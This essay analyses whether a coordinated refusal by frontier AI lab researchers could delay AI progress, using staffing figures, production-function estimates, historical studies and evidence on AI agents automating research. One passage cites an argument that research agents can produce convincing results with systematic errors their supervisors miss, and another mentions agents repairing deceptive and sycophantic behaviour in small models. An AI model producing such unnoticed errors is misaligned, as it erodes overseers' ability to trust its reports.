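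The overhang argument suggests that a delay would be most useful late, when safety researchers could spend it studying models similar to the ones they fear. But by then the labs may need researchers much less. In *What should you do next?*, 80,000 Hours now tells frontier-lab staff that they have rare expertise and influence "that may disappear soon". Researchers who wait until a pause would do the most good may no longer be able to cause one.

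## How scarce the people who build frontier models are

A lab can quickly replace people who refuse if many others can do the same work, which depends on their role. At a frontier lab, a few people decide what the next model should be and which research to bet on. A larger group, called training leads here, can run a large training effort or a major part of one, such as the data or the software that spreads training across thousands of chips. Many more researchers and engineers write code, build tests and run experiments.

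### The figure of 100 people

A common claim is that only about 100 people in the world can make a state-of-the-art model. A venture capitalist gave this figure in an early 2025 Brookings article, attributing it to "an accomplished AI technologist". The investor did not name the technologist, date the conversation or explain how anyone had counted, so the figure is a second-hand guess. The investor also said the number had grown as AI research became more popular and open-source models spread.

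It also depends on what "make" means. The research group Epoch AI tracks the computing power of five leading labs and the finances of six leading Chinese AI companies, according to its *Leading AI companies*. If only 100 people had the necessary skill, those eleven companies would have about nine each. That is believable if the technologist meant people who understand the whole process, from raw data to finished model. But a lab can do without such people if its specialists in chips, data and mathematics work well together. The figure could be roughly right for people who could start a new frontier lab, but far too low for people who could keep an existing one going.

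### Counting the staff

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 to 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*. These totals include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. There seem to be no public counts of researchers at Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), though Epoch AI (2025) found that DeepMind still had far more staff than either OpenAI or Anthropic.

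Headcounts are also hard to compare between companies. According to the notes to Epoch AI's *AI companies*, many OpenAI employees do support work that Google staff outside DeepMind would do, and a count of a company's AI division may miss AI researchers who work elsewhere in the company. Labs also differ in how much they outsource.

Job advertisements hint at the mix of roles in AI labs. The newsletter article *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* put research at 36% of DeepMind's openings, while sales and marketing made up about 40% of openings at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Advertisements show where a lab wants to grow, and its current staff may be quite different.

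Another approach is to count the contributors whom labs name in the technical reports on their models. LLMpeople's *Anthropic*, a page in an unofficial directory that uses these reports as evidence, lists 134 researchers, or about 2.5% of the company. One is a philosopher who works on alignment, so the list includes people who don't lead training. Such lists can also miss recent recruits and people whose work the company keeps secret, and they don't distinguish someone who helped for a week from someone who ran the project.

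Any estimate is rough because there is so little evidence. If a quarter to a third of Anthropic's staff build models, that is 1,300 to 1,800 people. The table uses an assumed range of 1,000 to 2,000 model builders for each of the five Western labs.

| Group | Rough number at the five labs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People who set research direction | 50 to 150 | A guess of 10 to 30 per lab |
| Training leads | 250 to 750 | A guess of 50 to 150 per lab |
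| Everyone who builds models, including both groups above | 5,000 to 10,000 | Staff totals and an assumed share |

The two smaller groups matter most to a refusal, and unfortunately their numbers are the least certain.

### What the pay shows

Pay is better evidence that researchers are scarce. In early 2025 the Brookings investor put packages for standout researchers at $5 million a year or more. By June some at OpenAI could earn over $10 million, according to Fortune (2025). Meta offered far more that year to recruit its rivals' staff. One recruit, whose package was reportedly worth more than $1 billion, left Meta in September 2026 after a year (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*).

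High pay now extends well beyond star researchers. Kabir reports that the average Anthropic employee cost the company $106,920 a month in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 million a year. OpenAI's British company employed an average of 110 people in 2025, at about £2.3 million each (Ingham, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, 2026). That was double the previous year's £1.1 million, and roughly two thirds of it came as shares, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星*, 2026). The top packages go to researchers, but the London office also employs people in sales and government affairs, who are presumably much easier to replace. So these averages partly reflect the labs' wealth and the value of their shares, rather than how scarce their staff are.

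Even the pay packages for elite researchers don't prove that nobody else could do the job. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about six times what it spent on staff. If one researcher's decisions make that compute 1% more productive than the next candidate's would, that is worth roughly $100 million a quarter. A lab could therefore sensibly pay a huge amount for someone only slightly better than the alternative. If that person refused to work, the lab would carry on with slightly less productive compute.

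Labs are also paying for speed. When a lead over rivals lasts only months, someone who can start today is worth far more to a lab than an equally able person who needs half a year to learn the job. High pay for this reason does support the case for a refusal, since the refusers want to delay the labs.

Some of the money probably buys secrets. Fortune reported that DeepMind was holding some researchers to clauses that kept them from joining a rival for six to 12 months, while paying them full salary not to work. That makes sense if their knowledge of current methods would help a competitor and will be outdated within a year. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that Apple has lost more than 400 employees to OpenAI and is suing it for allegedly using Apple's internal codenames to extract confidential information from prospective recruits. A researcher's secrets may be worth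 a great deal to a rival, but they give the researcher little leverage over their current employer, because colleagues who stay know them too.

### What a newcomer would lack

Some of what experienced researchers know is not written down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and an opinion article in The Blaze applies the idea to the feel people develop for guiding a model's training. In a large run, the model's error rate can jump without warning. Someone then has to decide whether to wait, change the settings or go back to an earlier saved version, and a bad decision can waste weeks of training on thousands of chips. Researchers also have to guess which improvements found in small models will work in a large one. When GPT-4 was the leading model, a guest on the podcast ChinaTalk said that people could work such things out only through long experimentation.

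Choosing experiments takes the same kind of judgement, and AI systems have not yet taken it over. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated research intern can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that people still set priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

Teams are hard to replace as well. Axios observed that research programmes depend on trust, institutional knowledge and people who have worked together for a long time. Even if a lab replaced a whole team with equally able strangers, it would lose some months while they learned to work together.

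This scarcity can be overstated. If its researchers walk out, a lab still keeps its code and the records of its past runs, including the failures, and some experienced people will probably stay. Many people have presumably since learned much of what was tacit knowledge at the time of GPT-4.

### How fast labs hire and train

Anthropic's growth is the best evidence that newcomers can learn the work. Even if nobody left, at least 4,360 of its 5,300 employees, or 82%, had been there for less than 21 months, so long service can't be essential to most jobs there. Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that the company had more than tripled once before, from 85 people to 300 within a year.

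Recruits don't need a background in the field either. Anthropic says on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that about half its technical staff had no prior experience of machine learning and about half have doctorates. It can evidently turn able software engineers, and probably scientists from other subjects, into useful colleagues. New graduates are also keen to join. At a machine-learning conference of thousands of researchers in Seoul in July 2026, a reporter for The Information found a constant line of young AI PhDs around OpenAI's booth. So junior people are not scarce, although the line doesn't show how many of them OpenAI would want to hire.

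It is much less clear how long a recruit takes to become useful, and no lab seems to publish a figure. An unofficial tracker, FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, found in August 2026 that several OpenAI posts had been open for more than two years, including a safety training research post open for 3.2 years. OpenAI probably leaves general advertisements up and hires through them repeatedly, in which case their age doesn't measure delay, though it may instead have found nobody good enough. Senior people take longer to arrive if their old employer enforces a waiting period. The forecasting site FutureSearch expects leave of six to 12 months to delay many senior hires at newer labs.

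Anthropic's recruits did, however, have experienced colleagues to teach them, which replacements after a mass refusal might not.

### How large a refusal would have to be

A simple model shows how much this matters. Take a lab with 1,500 people building models, of whom 100 are training leads, and assume the following:

- The lab hires 50 model-builders a month. Anthropic's workforce has grown by about 210 a month since the end of 2024, and this supposes that a quarter of them build models.
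- It can keep its main plans on schedule with 80% of its leads and 80% of its other model-builders, by dropping less important projects.
- Each lead can train one successor at a time, chosen from the other staff, and new leads can then train more.
- It cannot hire leads from other labs, because theirs are refusing too.

If 60 people refuse and none is a lead, the lab can rearrange its work at once and replace them with about five weeks of hiring. If all 60 are leads, only 40 leads remain. If training one person takes three months, those 40 can each train one successor in that time, which brings the lab back to 80. In general, getting back to 80 takes log₂(80 ÷ leads remaining) rounds of training, rounded up.

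| Leads who refuse | Leads remaining | Recovery if training takes one month | Recovery if training takes three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | Weeks, to rearrange work | Weeks, to rearrange work |
| 60 | 40 | 1 month | 3 months |
| 80 | 20 | 2 months | 6 months |
| 90 | 10 | 3 months | 9 months |

These figures estimate how long it would take to rebuild the staff. The next model would probably be delayed by less than this, because the people who stayed would still make some progress, even while spending part of their time teaching. The time needed to train new staff is the weakest assumption, and the result changes in direct proportion to it.

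A refusal that did not include the leads would have to be far bigger. If 560 of the other 1,400 people left, the lab would be 280 short of the 80% it needs, and hiring those 280 would take nearly six months. If only the people who set research direction refused, a training run already under way could continue, and the harm would appear later, when the lab had to choose what to try next.

Sixty leads at each of five labs comes to 300 people, or 3% to 6% of everyone building models at those labs. If the leads at only one lab refused, that lab could hire 40 from its competitors and recover as soon as the new hires were free to start.

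The July petition for a slowdown had more than 1,200 signatures, four times that number. But if all the signatories built models at labs like this one, were spread evenly across jobs and companies, and stopped work together, each lab would lose 16 of its 100 leads and 16% of its other model-builders. By these assumptions, it could rearrange its work within weeks. The signatories may well include more than their share of leads, since Curi describes elite researchers as the people behind the current dissent. Organisers would need to know how many leads signed, which they can't work out from the total number of signatures.

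## How much research slows when researchers stop and computers keep running

An economic production function, which calculates output from the quantities of inputs, can estimate how much research a lab would lose while it rebuilt its staff. The formulas below have two inputs, research labour and compute. They leave out AI systems that do research themselves, although such systems would weaken any refusal.

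### Two formulas for research output

Let R be a lab's research output in a month, L the research labour at work and C the compute available for research, and let each equal 1 in a normal month. The most common formula is called Cobb-Douglas:

R = L^a × C^(1 − a)

The weight a is between 0 and 1. If 1% of the labour stops, output falls by about a%. With equal weights, a is one half, and R is the square root of L × C. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, noted that the AI Futures Project's forecasters assume something similar for labour and compute.

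Cobb-Douglas fixes the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily compute can stand in for labour, at exactly 1. The constant-elasticity formula allows other values:

R = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, and ρ (rho) is a convenient way of writing it. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes. A lab short of people could, for example, test a hundred variants of an idea instead of having someone choose the best three. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra experiments help little without people to design and interpret them. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, and when σ is 0, the scarcer input alone determines the output.

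Suppose labour and compute have equal weights, compute stays at its normal level and 30% of the labour stops, so L is 0.7. In the Cobb-Douglas case, output is the square root of 0.7, or 84% of normal. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 0.7 + 0.5), or 82% of normal. The table gives output as a percentage of normal for refusals of three sizes.

| Labour that stops | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | σ = 2 |
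|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82% | 84% | 84% |
| 50% | 67% | 71% | 73% |
| 90% | 18% | 32% | 43% |

If 30% of the labour stops for six months, the lab loses about 16% of its research over that period, or roughly one month's worth, and the result is almost the same at all three elasticities. If 90% stops, the lab loses 3.4 months' research at an elasticity of 2 and 4.9 months' at 0.5. Substitutability therefore matters most in very large refusals, and the organisers of a smaller one can mostly ignore it unless the elasticity is close to zero. In that case, a 30% stoppage would cut output by nearly 30%, and the lab would lose almost two months' research.

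If the 1,200 signatories of the July petition supplied 16% of the labs' research labour and all stopped for six months, the labs would lose about two weeks of research, assuming equal weights in the Cobb-Douglas formula.

The formulas are least reliable for the largest refusals, because an elasticity that fits small changes in staff can't hold when there is no staff left. With σ at 2, output is still a quarter of normal with no researchers at all, which is absurd unless AI systems are running the research.

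L also measures effective labour, so 30% of it need not mean 30% of the people. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note from an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the top employee instead of the median one. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, and they concern a whole workforce rather than one exceptional researcher. But if the gap is anything like that large, a refusal by a few dozen of the best people could remove a far larger share of effective labour than their share of the workforce.

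### How much weight to give labour

When a refusal is small, the weight *a* matters much more than the elasticity, and equal weights were only a convenient assumption. Economists often infer the weight from spending. A lab that wants the most research for its money will shift its budget between chips and people until an extra dollar spent on either buys the same amount of research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that labour's weight then equals its share of the research budget.

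This method gives labour a weight of about a third. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guessed that compute accounts for 59% to 75% of labs' research spending, and used 67% as their central figure. Cunningham's team also cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. Labour's weight could be even lower now, since Anthropic recently spent about six times as much on compute as on staff, which would give labour a seventh. That ratio could be too high or too low for research alone, because much of the compute serves customers and many of the staff do no research.

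The next table uses the Cobb-Douglas formula to show how much research a lab would lose in a six-month stoppage.

| Weight on labour | Loss if 30% of labour stops | Loss if 90% stops |
|---|---|---|
| One seventh | 9 days | 51 days |
| One third | 20 days | 98 days |
| One half | 30 days | 125 days |
| Two thirds | 39 days | 143 days |

The budget share may understate what a lab would lose, because the method assumes that the lab can hire as many researchers as it wants at the going rate. If it wants another fifty people who can lead a training run but can't find them, those it already has are worth more to it than they cost, and their weight should be higher. The table therefore includes weights up to two thirds.

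*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute, partly because this simplifies the mathematics. Taken literally, this would mean that every researcher could leave without slowing progress, but the paper is about a shortage of chips. An appendix adds researchers to the model with a weight of about 0.67. That figure comes from Ho and Whitfill, who assigned it to compute, so Whitfill, Snodin and Becker seem to have swapped the two weights. The swap makes little difference to a forecast about chips, but it nearly doubles the estimated loss of research progress when 30% of researchers stop work.

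The loss in research may also overstate the delay to AI, because models improve partly through better algorithms and partly through more training compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that better algorithms have the same effect as multiplying training compute by about 3.5 each year. Training compute itself has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, though they warn that data since 2024 are scarce. On these numbers, algorithms account for a little under half of the combined growth. If the larger training runs went ahead on schedule, a 30-day loss of research would delay the next model by only about two weeks.

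It is very uncertain whether compute would keep growing during a refusal, because large training runs need experienced people to lead them. A refusal by those leaders would slow both algorithmic progress and the growth in compute, but a refusal by people who work only on new algorithms would not slow the growth in compute.

### Why the estimates of substitutability disagree

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the main attempt to measure the elasticity at AI labs, and it produced two very different answers. It uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu wanted to know whether a vast supply of AI systems doing research could speed up progress without more chips, but the same elasticity also helps determine how much progress slows when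 human researchers leave.

Their method relies on compute having become much cheaper relative to researchers over the decade. The more easily a lab can use compute in place of people, the more its compute per employee should have risen in response. The elasticity is the percentage rise in compute per employee when the price of labour relative to compute rises by 1%.

Measured this way, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu reasoned that testing an idea properly takes more compute as models get bigger. They therefore replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, which they measured by dividing its research compute by the compute it used to train its models. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable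 from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are useless without each other.

A hypothetical example shows how the same facts can give both results. Suppose that researchers' pay stays the same, the price of a unit of compute falls to a tenth, and a lab buys 100 times as much compute per researcher. Measured in units of compute, the elasticity is 2, because a tenfold fall in price has led to a hundredfold rise in use. But suppose that the lab's models have also grown so much that a near-frontier experiment takes 100 times as much compute. Each experiment then costs ten times what it used to, and the lab runs the same number per researcher as before. The elasticity is therefore 0 when counted in experiments, since the tenfold rise in their price did not change how many the lab runs per researcher.

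The disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments or have to test ideas at nearly full size. The first estimate is closer to the truth if small experiments are enough; otherwise, the second is.

Both versions have serious problems. If the first were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should have barely changed the estimate, but the estimate collapsed. It also fell to 0.89, just on the complements side of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. For the second version, they lacked yearly figures on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they concede that it could make the estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different ratio for OpenAI in 2024,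 when about 90% of its research and development compute went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio does no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but it could distort the estimate if the true ratio changed over time.

Forethought had already objected to the idea behind the second version. Over the previous ten years, training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run had fallen. If these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought saw no sign that it had. This is a good reason to doubt that the elasticity is zero, but it doesn't establish that it is 2.58.

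With equal weights, a 30% refusal would leave research output at 84% of normal under the first estimate and 70% under the second. A 90% refusal would leave it at 46% and 10%, respectively. If the 90% refusal lasted six months, the loss would equal 3.2 months of normal research under the first estimate and 5.4 months under the second.

For a refusal, the lower end of the range seems more plausible. Whitfill and Wu studied changes that labs made over years, but a lab facing a walkout would have to adapt within weeks. According to Forethought, studies of other industries usually find that inputs are harder to substitute in the short run, perhaps because firms need time to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Estimates for the wider economy correspond to elasticities between about 0.45 and 0.87, and one for American manufacturing is 0.7. At 0.7, a 90% refusal would leave output at 24%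 of its previous level. AI labs aren't much like factories, though, and could probably rearrange their work faster.

Research in 2026 has not settled the matter. Cunningham's team, which includes Whitfill and Wu, now calls the pair's earlier findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), published in October, says experimental compute could be a strong complement to research labour but leaves its role out of the model.

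Cunningham and colleagues propose that labs randomly give some teams more staff or more compute and compare their progress. Since that would be expensive, a lab could use AI workers in place of the extra staff, or ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. To estimate the effect of a refusal, it would be better to ask managers how much less their teams would achieve with half the researchers, because a team that gains little from doubling its staff may still lose a great deal from halving it, particularly if labour and compute are complements.

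### What researchers expect

Few researchers have answered a question close to this one. In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) and asked some of them how much less AI would have progressed if one of five inputs had been halved. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that these researchers rated halving researcher effort among the least damaging of the five changes.

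This slightly favours the sceptics. The question was about the whole field over years, not a sudden stoppage at the leading labs. The part on compute was also worded differently, in terms of a slower fall in cost, and the organisers suspected that some people had misread the question. The answers are also three years old, and frontier labs have changed a great deal since.

In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, interviewers asked AI researchers to imagine a company whose AI workers did every human task 30 times faster, with no extra compute for experiments. Each researcher picked a real project that had taken at least a month and discussed how much sooner it would have finished. Most said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run.

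The interviews were about adding labour, so the answers can't simply be reversed to predict the effect of losing it. But they raise the possibility that labs already have more ideas than their chips can test. Suppose that a lab has 100 researchers, that 80 of them could keep its chips fully busy, and that the chips are useless without researchers. If 20 refused to work, output wouldn't fall, because the others would work through the queue of waiting experiments. If 30 refused, output would fall to 87.5% of its original level, and if 90 refused, to 12.5%. A shortage of compute would therefore protect such a lab against a small refusal, but hardly at all against a very large one.

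Research ideas also differ in quality. If the people who refuse are the ones who know which experiments are worth running, the lab may keep its chips busy but get worse results, and a chart of chip use would not show the decline.

### When science loses people suddenly

Economists have studied what happens to research after researchers die or governments remove them. These losses were sudden and had little to do with how well the research was going, so their effects are easier to identify, although the losses were not strikes.

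*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) compared the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died prematurely with similar researchers whose eminent co-author was still alive. After the death, the surviving co-authors' quality-adjusted output of papers fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The effect depended more on how close their subjects were than on whether they worked in the same place, which suggests that the survivors had lost a source of ideas.

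Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) did a similar study of ordinary inventors in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, using American tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012. Eight years after an inventor's early death, surviving co-inventors earned about 4% less than comparable inventors and produced about 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations. The losses came mainly from close-knit teams, whose members had become more useful to one another the longer they worked together.

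The production functions above leave out this kind of loss because they hold the productivity of the people who stay constant. If 30% of the labour stops and the other 70% becomes 8% less productive, effective labour falls to 64% of normal. With equal weights, output falls to 80% rather than 84%, and a six-month stoppage delays research by about five weeks instead of one month. The correction is modest, though it could be larger in a lab where many people lose several close colleagues at once. The 15% figure for inventors describes the eighth year after a permanent loss, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a six-month refusal.

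Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) comes closest to comparing people with equipment. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German and Austrian universities, and during the Second World War Allied bombing destroyed many university buildings. Some science departments lost mainly people and others mainly buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much departments normally differ), while losing 10% of its buildings reduced it by about 0.05. The departments recovered from the bombing in the long run but not from the dismissals, and losing the most eminent scientists did particular harm.

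This is weaker evidence that a refusal would work than it first appears. A refusal does take away the scientists and leave the buildings, but compute is probably a much larger part of AI research than buildings were of German science, so we should not expect the same fourfold difference in AI. A mathematician in 1940 could do without a lecture hall far more easily than a lab today could do without its chips. The results also can't be converted into months of delay, because they are measured in standard deviations between departments.

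Waldinger's earlier study of the same dismissals, *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), gives less reason to expect a refusal to slow research. It found no evidence that scientists became less productive when their departments lost colleagues, even very good ones. This is compatible with the results for co-authors, because most people in a university department don't write papers together. Staff on a frontier model depend on one another much more than colleagues in a department do, so the evidence on co-authors and co-inventors is probably a better guide to what a refusal would do.

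Losing a leading scientist can also open a field to others. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin followed the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. Collaborators published less in those fields afterwards, while people who had never worked with the dead scientist published about 8% more. Other researchers were unusually likely to cite these newcomers' papers. Something similar could happen at an AI lab if the people who refuse had been holding back a rival approach. But newcomers in biology could bring their own grants and laboratories, whereas newcomers in frontier AI would need the compute of the lab whose staff had walked out, or of a competitor.

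The clearest difference is that the dead and almost all of the dismissed scientists never came back, whereas researchers on a six-month refusal plan to return. If they do, their teams will still know how to work together, and the lab will lose little beyond the research they didn't do while away. If many of them leave for good, or their employer won't take them back, the German departments are the more relevant precedent, and the damage could outlast the refusal by years.

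## Whether AI systems could do the work of researchers who refuse

The production functions include people and chips but not AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. Agents now do a good deal of the work at frontier labs, where they write code and start and monitor experiments. During a refusal, each researcher who stays can hand more work to agents to cover for some of those who left. If agents keep improving, a lab might eventually manage with very few researchers. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) expects that a few people operating a large computer will be able to do what once took thousands of experts. He was warning about the concentration of power, but such a lab could also keep working through a strike.

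### How much AI does at the labs in late 2026

Claude now writes more than 80% of Anthropic's code, up from the low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder called the real productivity gain unclear. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that no AI system can yet design and develop its own successor unaided. It adds that systems able to do so are not inevitable but could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

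OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026, its research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human time. As recently as May, the agents had worked less total time than the people. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If the heaviest users get useful work from that much AI, their colleagues could probably delegate much more than they do now, and a refusal would give them a strong reason to try.

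The figure of 3.1 would mean that OpenAI has about four times the research labour its staff provide only if an agent's day were worth as much as a person's. Agents still need steering. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The agents also work for particular researchers, so if half the researchers left and the rest ran no more agents than before, the lab would lose half its agent labour too. Agents can therefore make up for lost researchers only to the extent that those who stay can supervise more of them.

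OpenAI says it aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. That is only 15 months away, and OpenAI met its previous target, an AI research intern, on time. It divides research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating, and reports that agents did more of each in August than in January. But agents still have far to go, because high-level planning was still a minimal part of what they produced.

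### Research that agents already do better

The best evidence that agents could replace researchers comes from alignment research, which tries to make models behave as their developers intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to fix ten faults in small open models, including deception and a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on several public tests. The agents could see one another's scores and code, and they kept trying for up to 48 hours.

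For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat it. Running five agents for that long would have cost roughly $130, at about $4 an hour each, not counting the chips that trained the models. The researchers were paid $150 an hour each.

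The conditions favored the agents, and Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck. Researchers at frontier labs might also have done better with more time and stronger incentives.

They also started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. This result matters more for a refusal because it suggests that, on problems of this kind, a lab would lose little if the people who supplied the ideas walked out.

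In another experiment, closer to a lab's real work, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 took about 60 hours to test more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The best set brought that version's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training.

All of this is safety work, which many organisers would exempt from a refusal. But capability researchers in post-training also propose a change, train a model and score it, so the findings probably carry over to abilities that are easy to test, such as mathematics and programming.

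The agents had two advantages that frontier research often lacks. People had already chosen the faults and found reliable ways to measure them, and each attempt took very little compute. A total of 150 half-hour attempts on one chip takes 75 chip-hours. If each attempt had needed 1,000 chips for a week, the same search would have taken about 25 million chip-hours. When attempts take little compute, agents with mediocre judgement can succeed by trying nearly everything, but a lab planning a large pretraining run has to choose well the first time. How far agents could replace researchers therefore depends partly on whether small experiments are enough. Estimates of how easily compute can substitute for labour also differ depending on the answer to this question.

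### Work that still needs people

Choosing what to try seems to be the agents' main weakness. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for a human researcher. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the best models on general tests of agents. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

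This test measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong and who disagreed with one another fairly often even on these relatively clear cases. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with papers that people published in 2026. The proposals covered the right topics and methods but rarely included the specific approaches that researchers pursued. In blind reviews by experts, the AI proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Proposals unlike anything in the human papers did worst, so the models were not finding good ideas that people had missed.

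Agents also have trouble judging their own plans. In *rTaste* (2026), agents proposed cheap experiments based on a recent paper and predicted their results. The predictions beat a simple base rate, but there was no evidence that the experiment an agent picked as its best was better than the first one it wrote down.

These weaknesses limit what the agents' success with alignment faults shows. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to open-ended research, which is hard to measure with public tests and automated audits.

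Labs may also need people to notice mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when research is hard to check, agents can produce convincing results containing systematic errors that neither they nor their supervisors detect. That would hurt safety research more than capability work, since a lab can easily measure whether a model has improved at programming but not whether it would behave well in a situation nobody has tested. If a lab relied on agents after a walkout, its capability work might therefore hold up better than its safety work. This is a good reason for organisers to exempt safety researchers from a walkout.

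### What happens when only some tasks need people

Automation can make the remaining human tasks more valuable. OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become an important bottleneck. The people who do that work could then gain leverage, even while most of their colleagues lose theirs.

Suppose a lab has 20 planners, who choose experiments and interpret the results, and 80 builders, who write the code and run the experiments. (All numbers here are invented.) Everyone works 160 hours a month. Each project takes 20 hours of planning and 80 hours of building, so each group can handle 160 projects a month. The lab has enough chips for 300 projects a month. Builders cannot do the planners' job.

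If agents do most of the building, so that a builder spends only 10 hours on each project, the builders can handle 1,280 projects a month, but the planners can still handle only 160. If agents later take over three quarters of the planning as well, the planners can handle 640, and the lab is limited by chips rather than people. The table shows how many projects the lab completes in a month.

| What agents do | Everyone works | 40 builders refuse | 10 planners refuse |
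|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| Most of the building | 160 | 160 | 80 |
| Most of the building and most of the planning | 300 | 300 | 300 |

Once agents do most of the building, the lab loses no projects if half its builders refuse, but it loses half its output if ten planners, a tenth of the staff, refuse. When agents also do most of the planning, neither group's refusal has any effect. The evidence on research judgement suggests that the labs are now between the first two rows. The change from the second row to the third could be quick, because it depends on improving one kind of ability.

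Ten people can reach an agreement more easily than a thousand, but a company can also buy them off more easily. Some of the people who choose a lab's research are executives with large shareholdings. The lab would also have many idle builders it could retrain as planners. The bottleneck therefore gives a small group real leverage, but probably not for long, and it helps a refusal only if that group is willing to use it.

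### The argument for refusing soon

Many researchers expect their leverage to shrink. In a September CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), a researcher who had recently left a top AI company said self-improving AI might substantially reduce staff's bargaining power, because "you'll be able to replace many of the staff with models" that do the job as well. Staff at AI companies told CNN that this fear was one reason for their urgency. Axios found that some researchers have changed employers because of the same worry, trying to earn as much as they can while their skills still command a premium.

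If researchers' leverage is falling, those who intend to refuse should apparently do it soon. A successful early refusal would also slow the automation that threatens their leverage, since building automated researchers is capability work. But they also have to consider whether enough people would join, not just how long a delay the refusal could cause.

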